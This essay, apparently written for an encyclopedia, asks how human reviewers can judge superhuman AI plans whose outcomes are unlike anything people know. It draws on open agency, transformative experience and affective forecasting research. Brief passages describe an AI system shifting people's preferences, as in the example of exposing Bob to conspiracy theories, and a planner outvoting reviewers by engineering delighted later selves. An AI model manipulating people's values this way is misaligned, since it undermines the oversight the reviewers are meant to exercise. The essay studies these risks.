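# Judging whether outcomes of superhuman plans are desirable when they lie beyond human experience

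## Predicting an outcome and judging whether it is good

Judging the plans of a superhuman AI system is a problem in both moral philosophy and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It arises when a system far more capable than people proposes a plan whose results would be unlike anything people have experienced. The *planner* is the AI system that proposes plans and predicts their consequences. A *reviewer* is a person or group that must approve or reject a plan. The *outcome* is the state of the world that the planner expects, together with the path leading to it. A reviewer might receive a complete and truthful description of an outcome and still not know whether to want it.

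People already approve plans that they could never have written. A patient agrees to an operation without understanding the surgery, and a city council votes for a bridge without checking the engineers' calculations. They can do this because they know what outcome they want, such as a knee that bends or a shorter drive to work, and the expert supplies the means. A superhuman planner might also propose ends that no one has pursued before, and then the reviewer may not know how good it would be to achieve them.

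### People choose, AI systems advise

In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes an arrangement in which people review AI systems' plans. He wants it to replace the picture of a single powerful AI agent that has its own goals, makes plans people may be unable to read, and then acts on them. In an open agency, different systems do different parts of that work. People prompt several generative models with their goals, and the models return many different plans. Other systems compare and criticise the plans, and most plans go no further. Separate agents, with budgets and schedules, carry out the chosen plan in steps, while monitoring systems check the results and guide revisions. The AI need not be weak, because the arrangement only separates roles, and one very capable model could fill any or all of them.

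In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, Drexler writes that "Choice is a human function" and that AI systems support it by evaluating and explaining the options. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent synthesis of the same ideas, keeps that division and compares it to how large institutions work. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers pick one, and operational units carry it out. Spacecraft reach the Moon this way, although no single person understands the whole project.

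The comparison with the lunar programme holds up well for engineering, but it is less reassuring about choosing between plans, because the people who approved the programme had a fair idea of what a successful landing would amount to. Reviewers in an open agency have to judge whether a plan's outcome is desirable. For some plans this may be the task they do worst, yet it is the only one they cannot hand to a more capable system without giving up the choice.

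### Two questions about the same plan

A reviewer has to predict what will happen if the plan goes ahead, and then evaluate whether that outcome is desirable.

A proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, builds this separation into the software. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, describes how language models and human experts would write a formal simulation of the world, detailed enough to test plans in. People would separately list desiderata, the moral requirements for any plan, and a plan would need a proof that it meets them inside the simulation. Improving the simulation would not make this list more complete. Most of the requirements are prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's chance of dying, because davidad wants to avoid catastrophe without having to "solve the full value problem". He points out that a person who understands nothing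 about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. That seems right, but such a rule covers little, since a decibel meter doesn't measure whether the concert is worth attending. Davidad hopes such a list would keep people safe for a few weeks until something better is found. Kolly and Segerie think that relying on it for decades could be risky.

One could reply that judging whether an outcome is good is just another prediction. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) discusses AI models that predict human approval and disapproval. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a bolder proposal from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating these predictions as uncertain and incomplete. If a planner could do this well enough, the question of whether an outcome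 is good would become the question of whether people would prefer it, which has a factual answer.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treats preferences as being about complete futures and notes that experience changes them. This raises the question of whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035, or some average of the two. Even perfectly predicting what the person would choose in each year would not show which choice ought to count. And if the person has no preference about some future, there is no preference to predict.

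From here on, we assume that the planner predicts accurately and reports honestly. This is a strong assumption, since a real planner might be mistaken or might deceive its reviewers, and much AI safety research is about those failures. The assumption isolates the problem of evaluation, because better forecasts will not resolve any difficulty the reviewers still have.

### The shared-memory plan

Suppose a planner proposes a programme that would, within sixty years, have most people exchanging memories directly and living for centuries. They would no longer have private minds, or families in today's form, and they would report high satisfaction with their lives. Reviewers must approve or reject the programme, and the planner will answer any factual question they ask about this world, down to how often people quarrel and what they do in the afternoons.

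Suppose a plan would lead to a world where people exchange memories. People judging the plan might try to picture a day in that world, but they would fail, because nobody alive knows what it is like to remember a stranger's childhood from the inside. A happy inhabitant of the future faces the same difficulty in Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* reprints in part. The inhabitant urges present readers to choose that life but worries that any description will mystify them. Philosophers call an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not know without it and also changes their core preferences. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, disputes that parenthood is transformative, but memory exchange surely would be. L. A. Paul's argument that people cannot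 rationally choose such experiences by imagining how they would turn out therefore applies to it.

The reviewers will have feelings about the plan anyway. A reviewer who shudders at the thought of strangers in their head is making an *affective forecast*, a prediction of how they will feel in a future situation, and such forecasts can be wrong. If an honest planner predicts that the same reviewer would be content after a year, the shudder was a bad forecast, but this doesn't establish that the contented reviewer would be living well.

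A reviewer who pictures the outcome correctly and forecasts their own feelings correctly may still have no preference about it. Suppose the outcome involves shared memory, and the reviewer values both closeness and privacy. They learned both values in a world where no one had direct access to another person's mind, so it is unclear how much closeness counts in favour of shared memory, how much privacy counts against it, or whether either value applies. A person has *incomplete preferences* when, for some pairs of outcomes, they rank neither above the other and do not count them as equal either. Flipping a coin is reasonable between equals, but it is much harder to defend when the reviewer has no ranking and the choice will shape the next few centuries.

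The shared-memory plan would also change the reviewers' own standards. People who have absorbed thousands of other lives will care about different things, and they are the ones who report the high satisfaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the general worry that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, nobody can tell a system that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what people come to want. This would hold even if the planner had no intent to manipulate anyone, because exchanging memories itself changes people's preferences.

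These four obstacles are worth distinguishing because removing one can leave the others in place or make them worse. For example, a lifelike simulation of shared memory might overcome the reviewer's failure of imagination while also changing the reviewer's preferences.

### Advance approval and later approval

*Advance approval* is a judgment in favour of an outcome that people make before it happens and before it has changed them. *Later approval* comes from people who live in the outcome, which may have changed them. High satisfaction is not quite the same as later approval, because being glad that something happened means preferring it to what would have happened otherwise, which Harman (2009) distinguishes from feeling happy in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. So suppose the planner also predicts that the people of the shared-memory world, looking back, will be glad that the reviewers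 said yes.

That still does not settle the vote, because the two kinds of approval can conflict. The cleanest treatment comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A standard model of decision-making scores every step with one reward function. Theirs uses a reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the AI system's action, and $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If that state moves from $\theta_0$ at the start to $\theta_H$ at the end, a single future has two totals:

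$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The total on the left is the value of the whole future by the original person's standards, which are also the standards used in advance approval. The total on the right uses the standards of the person who exists at the end.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob has an AI system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. He wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but once he believes them, he wants to see them always, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. Scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at the time doesn't help. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more steps the highest-scoring policy is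 to keep exposing him. Most people will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. For example, the AI system could be giving reading lessons to a reluctant pupil. We can't tell from the numbers alone which story is the right one, and the satisfaction figures for the shared-memory world have the same defect.

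Approving an outcome in advance can also be a mistake, because people may dislike it once they live with it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes it. A system that acts on his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there indefinitely. Reviewers who approve a noble but tiring future for other people would be doing much the same.

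Harman explains why the judgment of people who have lived with an outcome should not automatically prevail, even though they know what the life is like. "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason to stay in and finish a paper instead of going to a film, but a terrible reason to take a drug that ruins a person's judgment and leaves them delighted with the results. Her harder cases involve no delusion. In one, someone who likes challenging authority predicts that serving in the Army Reserves would make them respect authority and be glad of the change. Harman argues that even this prediction does not show that they should join. In another, parents of a deaf baby foresee that if they decline a cochlear implant, they will love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad of their choice. They would be just as glad had they chosen the implant, so the same reasoning supports both options.

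This applies to the shared-memory plan. If the reviewers vote no, people sixty years later may be just as glad that they still have private minds and families. People's approval of the future they live in doesn't show whether it is better than another, which is also a problem for proposals to delegate the decision to future selves.

Much seems to depend on how the preferences changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways preferences change, and argues that asking what people would want with better information deals only with changes in their beliefs. Even small changes are hard to classify. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people's moral judgments over several sessions and found groups who considered fewer features of each case over time. Their answers would change in the same way whether they had stopped weighing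 all the information, in which case the earlier answers deserve more weight, or had worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones do.

Medicine already faces a version of this conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes advance directives as instructions that patients leave for medical decisions after they have lost the capacity to decide. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells the best-known case, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Margo has advanced dementia, and a medical student who visited her called her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks readers to imagine that years earlier she had refused all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now catches pneumonia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the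 Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* agrees with Dworkin that the earlier Margo's decision should prevail. It also reports the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser's reply that the present Margo is a new person whom the directive does not bind. *Advance decisions in dementia* also defends the present patient, arguing that people with dementia keep some right to autonomy.

Margo's case differs from this one in two ways, and both weaken the reviewers' position. Dworkin sides with the earlier Margo because she was competent when she wrote the directive and no longer is, but people who share memories may reason better than their reviewers. Margo was also deciding about her own body, whereas the reviewers are deciding for others, many of whom are not yet born.

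### The cost of refusing

To be cautious, reviewers might reject anything unfamiliar. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar but more precise rule, which counts a policy as *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. When the person's possible selves disagree sharply, as the two Bobs do, doing nothing may be the only policy that meets this standard. The paper compares eight standards, and each one either permits influence that people may not want or is so risk-averse that it rules out most useful action.

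A rule against unfamiliar outcomes would still allow large improvements. Russell estimates that giving everyone on Earth a respectable developed-country living standard would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and he thinks general-purpose AI could do it with existing technologies. But the last tenfold rise in output per person, between 1820 and 2010, needed railways, electricity, aeroplanes and the Internet, and a consistent ban on unfamiliar outcomes would have stopped much of it. The harm of refusing is even clearer in the shared-memory case, where people would die at eighty who would otherwise have lived for centuries.

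Delay also has disadvantages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, expects fast AI progress to bring both dangers and large opportunities to improve people's lives, and argues that people cannot always leave the hard decisions to later AI systems. In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture at Oxford, Clark (2026) describes the choice as exploring the future or retreating from the present. That wording favours exploration more than the arguments so far can justify, but Clark is right that retreat is also a choice. Voting no would not preserve today's preferences, which will keep changing without the plan. Sixty years after a refusal, the world may also contain people whose values the reviewers would struggle to recognise.

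## Choosing a life one cannot know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul developed her argument about transformative experiences for individuals deciding about their own lives. The argument must hold for them before it can raise a problem for a panel of reviewers voting on the shared-memory plan.

Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it and love it. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, so no people are killed. They say that life has a purpose it never had before, but they can't explain what it is like to someone who is still human. Whether you accept or refuse, you have to decide without knowing what life as a vampire would be like. Your friends' enthusiasm helps less than it seems to, because it reflects the preferences they have as vampires,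 which differ from your human ones.

### Why the value goes missing

In standard decision theory, a chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest expected value:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, v(o)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $o$ is an outcome, $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the person chooses $a$, and $v(o)$ is how good the outcome would be. If any value is missing, the person can't calculate a total to compare. Paul also requires evidence for the values, so the person can't make one up.

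In personal decisions, Paul argues, people get these values by imagining themselves in each outcome. They want to know its *subjective value*, the value to them of what it would be like to live through it, which she takes to include more than pleasure and pain. But people can't imagine some experiences without having had them. Her small-scale example is a breakfast in Thailand with a choice of ripe pineapple or ripe durian, a fruit that some people call ambrosia and others compare to vanilla ice cream eaten beside a sewer. Someone who has never tasted durian can't say which fruit they would enjoy more. In Paul's terms, the value of eating the durian is not defined for them, so they have no preference based on taste.

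Someone who has never tasted durian can flip a coin over whether to have it for breakfast, because little is at stake. Prospective parents also can't know what the experience they are choosing will be like, but their stakes are much higher. On Paul's account, the most important part of parenthood is the attachment to one particular child, who doesn't exist when they are deciding. Imagining themselves with a baby is therefore closer to writing fiction than to gathering evidence. Unlike tasting durian, having a child will also change what they care about.

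Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, argue that people facing such a choice cannot make well-evidenced predictions of how good the outcome will be. They call this ignorance rather than uncertainty, and point out that making the choice never fully removes it. A new parent, for example, learns what parenthood is like but still can't compare it with the childless life they would otherwise have led.

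### Choosing in order to find out

Paul suggests that people can still make such choices by asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Discovery has its own value, *revelatory value*, whether or not the experience is pleasant, and people can assess it in advance because they know whether they want to find out.

Choosing something to discover what it is like makes sense for the durian. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts this reason for trying new tastes in safe surroundings, but thinks it sounds frivolous for larger choices, as when someone says they joined a war because they wanted to know how fighting felt. Kauppinen, in *What’s So Great About Experience?*, makes the same complaint about parenthood, arguing that it may be good to learn that one hates being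 a parent, but that this gain is tiny compared with the harm of being a parent who hates it. He adds that Paul told him in correspondence she doesn't fully endorse the view that discovery is enough to justify a major life decision.

If a discovery is valuable because of how it feels, the chooser also needs to know how this particular discovery will feel. Bykvist reports that finding out what vegemite tastes like was nothing like finding out what parenthood is like, so the chooser still lacks the knowledge they were missing at the start. If the person simply wants to know what the experience is like, this difficulty disappears, but their curiosity is then an ordinary desire that they must weigh against everything else at stake.

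Curiosity is an even weaker reason for reviewers to approve a plan. A person who becomes a vampire out of curiosity at least learns what it is like, but many of the people voting on a sixty-year programme will die before it finishes. They would also be using other people's lives to satisfy their curiosity.

### Where critics resist the argument

Some critics deny that the usual examples are beyond imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several such objections. Someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already knows part of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination could imagine it by scaling up from babysitting. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, adds that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. A childless person may know enough about parenthood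 to judge roughly how good it would be without fully knowing what it is like. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, Paul concedes part of this in the afterword, where she allows that only some features of an experience may bear on its value.

Paul replies that parenthood is not transformative for people who already have closely related experience. This protects her argument but limits it to fewer cases. The encyclopedia notes that the objections are weakest when someone gains or loses a whole sense, because nothing in their past is similar enough. Exchanging memories looks more like gaining a sense than like babysitting, so Paul's premise probably holds in the case that matters here. Whether people generally predict unfamiliar experiences less accurately than familiar ones is a separate, empirical question, which researchers have tested in a meta-analysis.

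A second group of critics accepts that nobody can imagine the experience but denies that anyone needs to. The encyclopedia describes a mystery box invented by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that no one can describe, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Bykvist makes the same point about becoming a vampire. If liking a life is what makes it good for you, you only need evidence that you will like being a vampire, and you can get it without knowing what being one is like.

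The first of Paul's two replies is that other people's reports may not apply to you. The philosopher Sarah Moss illustrates this with a survey in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't take the 50% figure as her own chance. The same worry applies to traits that no survey has measured.

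The reply is good against surveys but fails against an accurate planner. By assumption, the planner can forecast how this particular reviewer would respond, so it doesn't matter whether she resembles the average person.

Paul's other reply concerns *authenticity*, by which she means choosing in a way that respects who you are now. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she reads evidence that she would be happier without one and decides to remain childless. Paul finds this bizarre and says Sally has given up her autonomy. Bykvist can't see why, since Sally wanted to be happy and used relevant information about how to achieve that. He seems right, provided happiness was what she wanted from having a child.

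Paul gave a case that is harder to answer in a talk for Edge, an online magazine. A woman loves her life without children and regards being child-free as part of who she is. All her friends say, and every study indicates, that if she had a child, she would come to think parenthood the best way to live. If she maximises expected value on this evidence, she should replace herself with someone who disagrees with her about how to live. Unlike Sally, whose evidence helped her get what she already wanted, this woman has a reason to want something else only if she already cares about satisfying the preferences she would come to have.

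### Unknown values and missing values

The objection that goes deepest into the decision theory is that being unsure of a value is different from having no value to use. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue on these lines that Paul's problem is not a general one. The chooser can list several hypotheses about how good the experience would be and give each a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that vampire life would be worth 8 to them and a 30% chance that it would be worth −4. Its expected value is then

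$$0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times (-4) = 4.4$$

and they can compare this with the value of staying human. Bykvist compares them to people who buy wine without tasting it first. They rely on critics, and when the critics disagree they give more weight to those they trust.

Paul can ask where the 70% came from. Sebo and Paul doubt that speculative estimates are very useful when nobody can tell which past cases resemble the current one, and Bykvist agrees that a chooser with no reasonable basis for any probabilities would face a genuine problem. He connects Paul's cases to research on *growing awareness*, in which people know an option has consequences they can't yet conceive of. But his method seems workable for most real decisions. Would-be parents are far from totally ignorant, because they can read the research and ask people they trust how parenthood affected them and why.

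Another objection is that how a life feels is only part of what makes it good. Kauppinen lists achievement, friendship and meaning among the things that matter more in major decisions. Some couples have a child because it is the next stage of their relationship, and other people remain childless because they are devoted to a cause. Neither group needs to know what parenthood is like. Paul agrees that people can decide on such grounds, or on moral ones. But she answers that they would then leave out something they care about, which is how their life will feel, since they are choosing their own future and will have to live it themselves.

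That answer is somewhat convincing for a parent but less so for a reviewer. Reviewers are voting on how billions of other people will live, so they have no special claim to decide by how the result would feel to themselves. They should ask about justice, freedom and friendship anyway, although it is unclear what would count as a friendship between people with no private minds.

An honest planner is like the crystal ball in Bykvist's thought experiment, which shows a man exactly how happy and wealthy he would be as a parent, what would happen to his career, and how happy the child would be. If the man still can't evaluate the outcome because he doesn't know the exact texture of the experience, Bykvist calls him a "texture fetishist" and thinks that such people are rare and that nobody is rationally required to be one. A reviewer could read the planner's entire forecast and still be undecided,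 for the more ordinary reason that she doesn't know how much to count the satisfaction of people whose values have changed. Bykvist similarly thinks transformative choices are hard mainly because they alter people's deepest values, and much less because people can't know every detail of how the new life would feel.

### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from a decision he had struggled with for over a decade, whether to adopt a child. He knew becoming a parent might change how much he valued time with friends, and he didn't know which set of values to consult. He proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and choosing the option with the highest weighted average of the selves' ratings.

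In his main example, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now rates police work 3 and conservation 5, because the police would give her little room for self-direction. If she joins, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will rate police work 10. Conservation would leave her values as they are. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of $\alpha$ and her later self a weight of $1-\alpha$, police work scores $3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$ and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

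The same arithmetic can serve for a reviewer. Suppose her present and later selves rate the status quo and a proposed new world like this:

| | Present self | Later self | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| New world | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

Equal weights favour the new world. If $w$ is the weight on the present self, the two options tie when

$$6w + 3(1-w) = 2w + 9(1-w)$$

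which gives $w = 0.6$. Above that, the status quo wins.

This calculation lets the later self rate the status quo, although she will exist only if the new world does. Pettigrew instead scores each outcome by the selves who exist in it, so if refusing the plan would leave the reviewer's values unchanged, the status quo scores 6 whatever the weights. The new world scores higher only if $2w + 9(1-w)$ exceeds 6, which happens when $w$ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights, the status quo now wins by 6 to 5.5, which reverses the earlier verdict even though the ratings and weights are the same.

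Sebo and Paul discuss these two ways of counting. Consulting only the selves that each option would produce is simpler, but those selves' preferences can form a cycle. A person's academic self might wish she had become a lawyer, her lawyer self might wish she had gone into banking, and her banker self might wish she had stayed in academia. Consulting every possible self avoids this, but it counts the preferences of people who may never exist.

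The numbers also need a common scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging temperatures taken in Celsius in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit in the other. If the later self uses bigger numbers for the same strength of feeling, and her ratings should have been 1.5 and 4.5, then counting all the ratings equally gives the status quo 3.75 and the new world 3.25. Pettigrew measures strength of preference by the gambles people would accept, as Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*. Someone who finds a guaranteed trip to Italy as attractive as a 75% chance of their best outcome and a 25% chance of their worst rates Italy at 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Randell objects that risk is sometimes part of what makes an experience worth having, as it is for mountaineers, and that gambles will then mismeasure its value. Even a perfect measure of each self's preferences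 would not show how one self's 9 compares with another's. According to the encyclopedia, Paul doubts that such comparisons make sense, citing research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare.

The choice can also depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines that he might adopt a girl called Sophie, who could be an introvert or an extrovert. When he treats "being Sophie's parent" as a single outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he separates the two personalities and tracks how his feelings about each would change as he got to know her, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves will ever care about. Reviewers could ask the planner for such a description, but they might not understand the parts that matter only to the later people.

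### What could fix the weight

Standard decision theory gives weight only to the present self's preferences, which Sebo and Paul call the *ex ante privilege view*. This view is attractive because people act only on preferences they recognise as their own, but it seems arbitrary if the later self will be just as informed and rational. Their *equal weight view* gives both selves' preferences the same weight, but may require people to act on values they feel alienated from.

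Pettigrew answers in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) that the present self decides on behalf of all of a person's selves and so owes the others something like a moral duty. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices. The present self may count for a bit more. He admits that these duties leave a lot of room. In the reviewer's case, they probably allow both 0.43 and 0.6.

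One promising idea is to give different kinds of preference different weights. Bykvist, borrowing a distinction from Derek Parfit, separates preferences that are conditional on their own persistence from those that express ideals. He likes fermented cabbage and wants to eat it in the future only if he still likes it then. He also wants to be honest in the future, even if he stops caring about honesty. The later self's preferences should therefore decide nearly everything on matters of taste, but the present self has a reason to insist on its ideals. This would settle much of the child-free woman's case if she could say which kind of preference hers is. Reviewers would have to ask the same question about privacy, and they might disagree.

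A fixed weight is also easy to exploit. In the version where both selves rate both worlds, replace the later self's 9 with any higher rating $L$. The new world wins whenever $w$ is below

$$\frac{L-3}{L+1}$$

With $L = 30$ that is about 0.87, and it approaches 1 as $L$ grows. A planner that can influence what people come to value could therefore outvote almost any present self by producing a sufficiently delighted later one. Capping the scale would limit this, but someone has to choose the cap. Without a cap, the reviewers would need to discount delight that comes from a bad change in values, and they would have to use their present values to recognise such a change. Sebo and Paul see no clean solution, because people who use their own standards to judge whose preferences count risk bias, and it is unclear how they could judge at all if they set all their standards aside.

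### From one life to everyone's

Sebo and Paul extend the problem from individuals to groups. They write about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, but their reasoning applies more widely. Groups have values in the relevant sense when they endorse statements or act on consistent priorities. A company that hires someone, or a society that opens its borders, may end up with preferences it did not have when it decided.

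Sebo and Paul describe a trade-off: a group will reason more reliably if it considers only futures its members can imagine, but it may miss the best options, while considering everything may lead it to pursue goals that its members can't imagine, let alone endorse. They don't favor either approach, and they warn that the right one for a person or a household may be wrong for a large group.

Parts of Paul's argument are weaker when the choice is about a world. Moss worried that a woman can't tell whether she is typical, but someone choosing for a whole population needs to know how the population will fare, so the overall percentages are what matter. According to the encyclopedia, one of Paul's objections to Pettigrew is that he treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. This objection is also weaker in the reviewers' case, where most of those selves are other people, so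 his method may suit collective choices better than the personal ones he designed it for. But the weights then become a question of fairness between people, which a duty to one's own later selves can't settle.

Choosing for other people at all also becomes harder to justify. Akhlaghi, in *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become. The right rests on the value of having some part in making oneself, and it is strong enough that even talking a friend out of going to university needs a justification. Other considerations can outweigh it, as when someone wants to find out what a killing spree is like. Akhlaghi is concerned with people who try to prevent a transformation, as reviewers would for everyone who wanted the shared-memory plan if they rejected it. Approving the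 plan seems to need at least as much justification, because it would impose a transformation on people who had not chosen it.

The right is less useful to people born after the plan takes effect. They would grow up exchanging memories, so they would have no earlier self to betray and would never get to accept or decline the practice. For them the new life would not be transformative in Paul's sense, and any conflict over values would be between them and the reviewers.

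## How well people predict their feelings about unfamiliar outcomes

L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine what a transformative experience would be like before they have it. If so, they should be bad at predicting how it will make them feel. Psychologists can test this by recording people's predictions and comparing them with how they later feel. The results matter for reviewers because a reviewer who reads a plan with dread or longing is already making an affective forecast.

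### How a forecasting study works

In a typical study, researchers ask people to predict how happy they would be some time after an event, such as their candidate winning an election. After the event happens, they ask the same people or a comparable group how happy they are. The predictions are usually more extreme than the actual feelings. This tendency to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings is called the *impact bias*. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), two psychologists who did much of the early research, describe people who overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up or, for academics, five years after being denied tenure.

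One proposed cause of errors in predicting feelings is *focalism*, which means concentrating on a single event and forgetting that the rest of life will continue. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of college football fans who overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how often they would think about the game. Their forecasts improved when researchers first had them consider what else they would be doing that week.

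People also expect to feel bad for longer than they do, because they are mostly unaware of the mental processes that soften bad feelings and so leave them out of their forecasts. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) calls these processes the "psychological immune system".

How good the forecasts are depends on the measure. Suppose a person makes $n$ forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and later reports the feelings $e_1, \dots, e_n$. *Absolute accuracy* concerns the size of the gap between them, and *relative accuracy* concerns whether they rise and fall together:

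$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - e_i) \qquad\qquad \text{relative accuracy} = \operatorname{corr}(f, e)$$

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between absolute and relative accuracy with someone whose happiness is usually 50 out of 100. They forecast 80 for some occasion and then feel 60. Their forecast is 20 points too high, but they are right that they will feel happier than usual. An earlier meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found that people's absolute accuracy is poor and their relative accuracy is better, though still modest. The average correlation between forecasts and feelings was 0.28, so forecasts accounted for about 8% of the variation in feelings.

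Reviewers need both kinds of accuracy. With relative accuracy alone, they might be able to tell which of two plans they would enjoy more. But to weigh their discomfort with shared memory against an extra century of life, they need to know how strong the discomfort would be.

### The dispute over how researchers ask

Levine and colleagues argued that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. Someone who has just imagined Barack Obama winning an election, and is then asked how happy they will feel "in general", may take this to mean how happy they will feel about Obama. After the election, researchers ask only how happy the person is these days, and the person may be thinking about something else.

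To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Obama's supporters forecast almost the same happiness whether they were asked about life in general (7.43 out of 9) or about his victory (7.50). After the election, supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were much happier in general than they had forecast, with an effect size of 1.44, but those asked specifically about Obama's election were about as unhappy as they had expected. (The effect size is Hedges's $g$, the gap between the average forecast and the average feeling in units of the ratings' standard deviation. Psychologists call 0.8 large.)

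The correlation between forecasts and feelings was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 is somewhat inflated as a measure of forecasting accuracy because it pools Obama's supporters and opponents, and anyone could have predicted that his supporters would be happier about his victory.

In another experiment, Levine and colleagues made the general question clearer. Students who got a lower exam grade than they expected had forecast a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 but later reported 6.36. Other students first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Those who then did worse than expected had forecast 5.40 and reported 6.03, so clarifying the question reduced the error by about two-thirds.

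Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The average effect size depended heavily on what researchers asked after the event, and when:

| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that Levine and colleagues had left out contrary studies, misclassified and miscoded others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. With Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the effect size for specific questions rises to 0.53 after a delay and 0.50 immediately, which would mean that people overestimate even their feelings about the event itself.

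In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies without applying the same rule to all of them. They also ran a new experiment to test a disputed point, whether a delay of a few minutes matters. People who read a summary of a news story about a child's death predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, and their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. Readers of the full story reported an average of 4.33 if asked immediately, but only 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

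The experiments seem more persuasive than either side's averages because they vary the question while keeping the event the same, and each average for specific questions comes from only seven studies. Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. Levine and colleagues concede that clearer wording reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, and that people may still misjudge how long or how often they will have a feeling.

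Reviewers can use one distinction from this dispute, between a person's general mood and their feelings about a particular thing. Levine and colleagues mention a study in which people's everyday moods were the same a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as before, yet they felt intense sadness, fear and anger when asked about the attacks. Levine and colleagues also note that parents who lost a child years ago may feel about as well from day to day as they did before, but nobody would conclude that the loss didn't matter. A planner that predicts high satisfaction in the shared-memory world is predicting general mood, so reviewers should also ask how people there would feel when they thought about the privacy they had given up.

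### Forecasts about tomorrow and next week

Most of this research concerns rare events, but Moeck and colleagues studied ordinary life. In their first study, 209 adults in Australia used their phones to rate eight emotions from 0 to 100 up to nine times a day for a week. Each evening, they also predicted how they would feel the next day.

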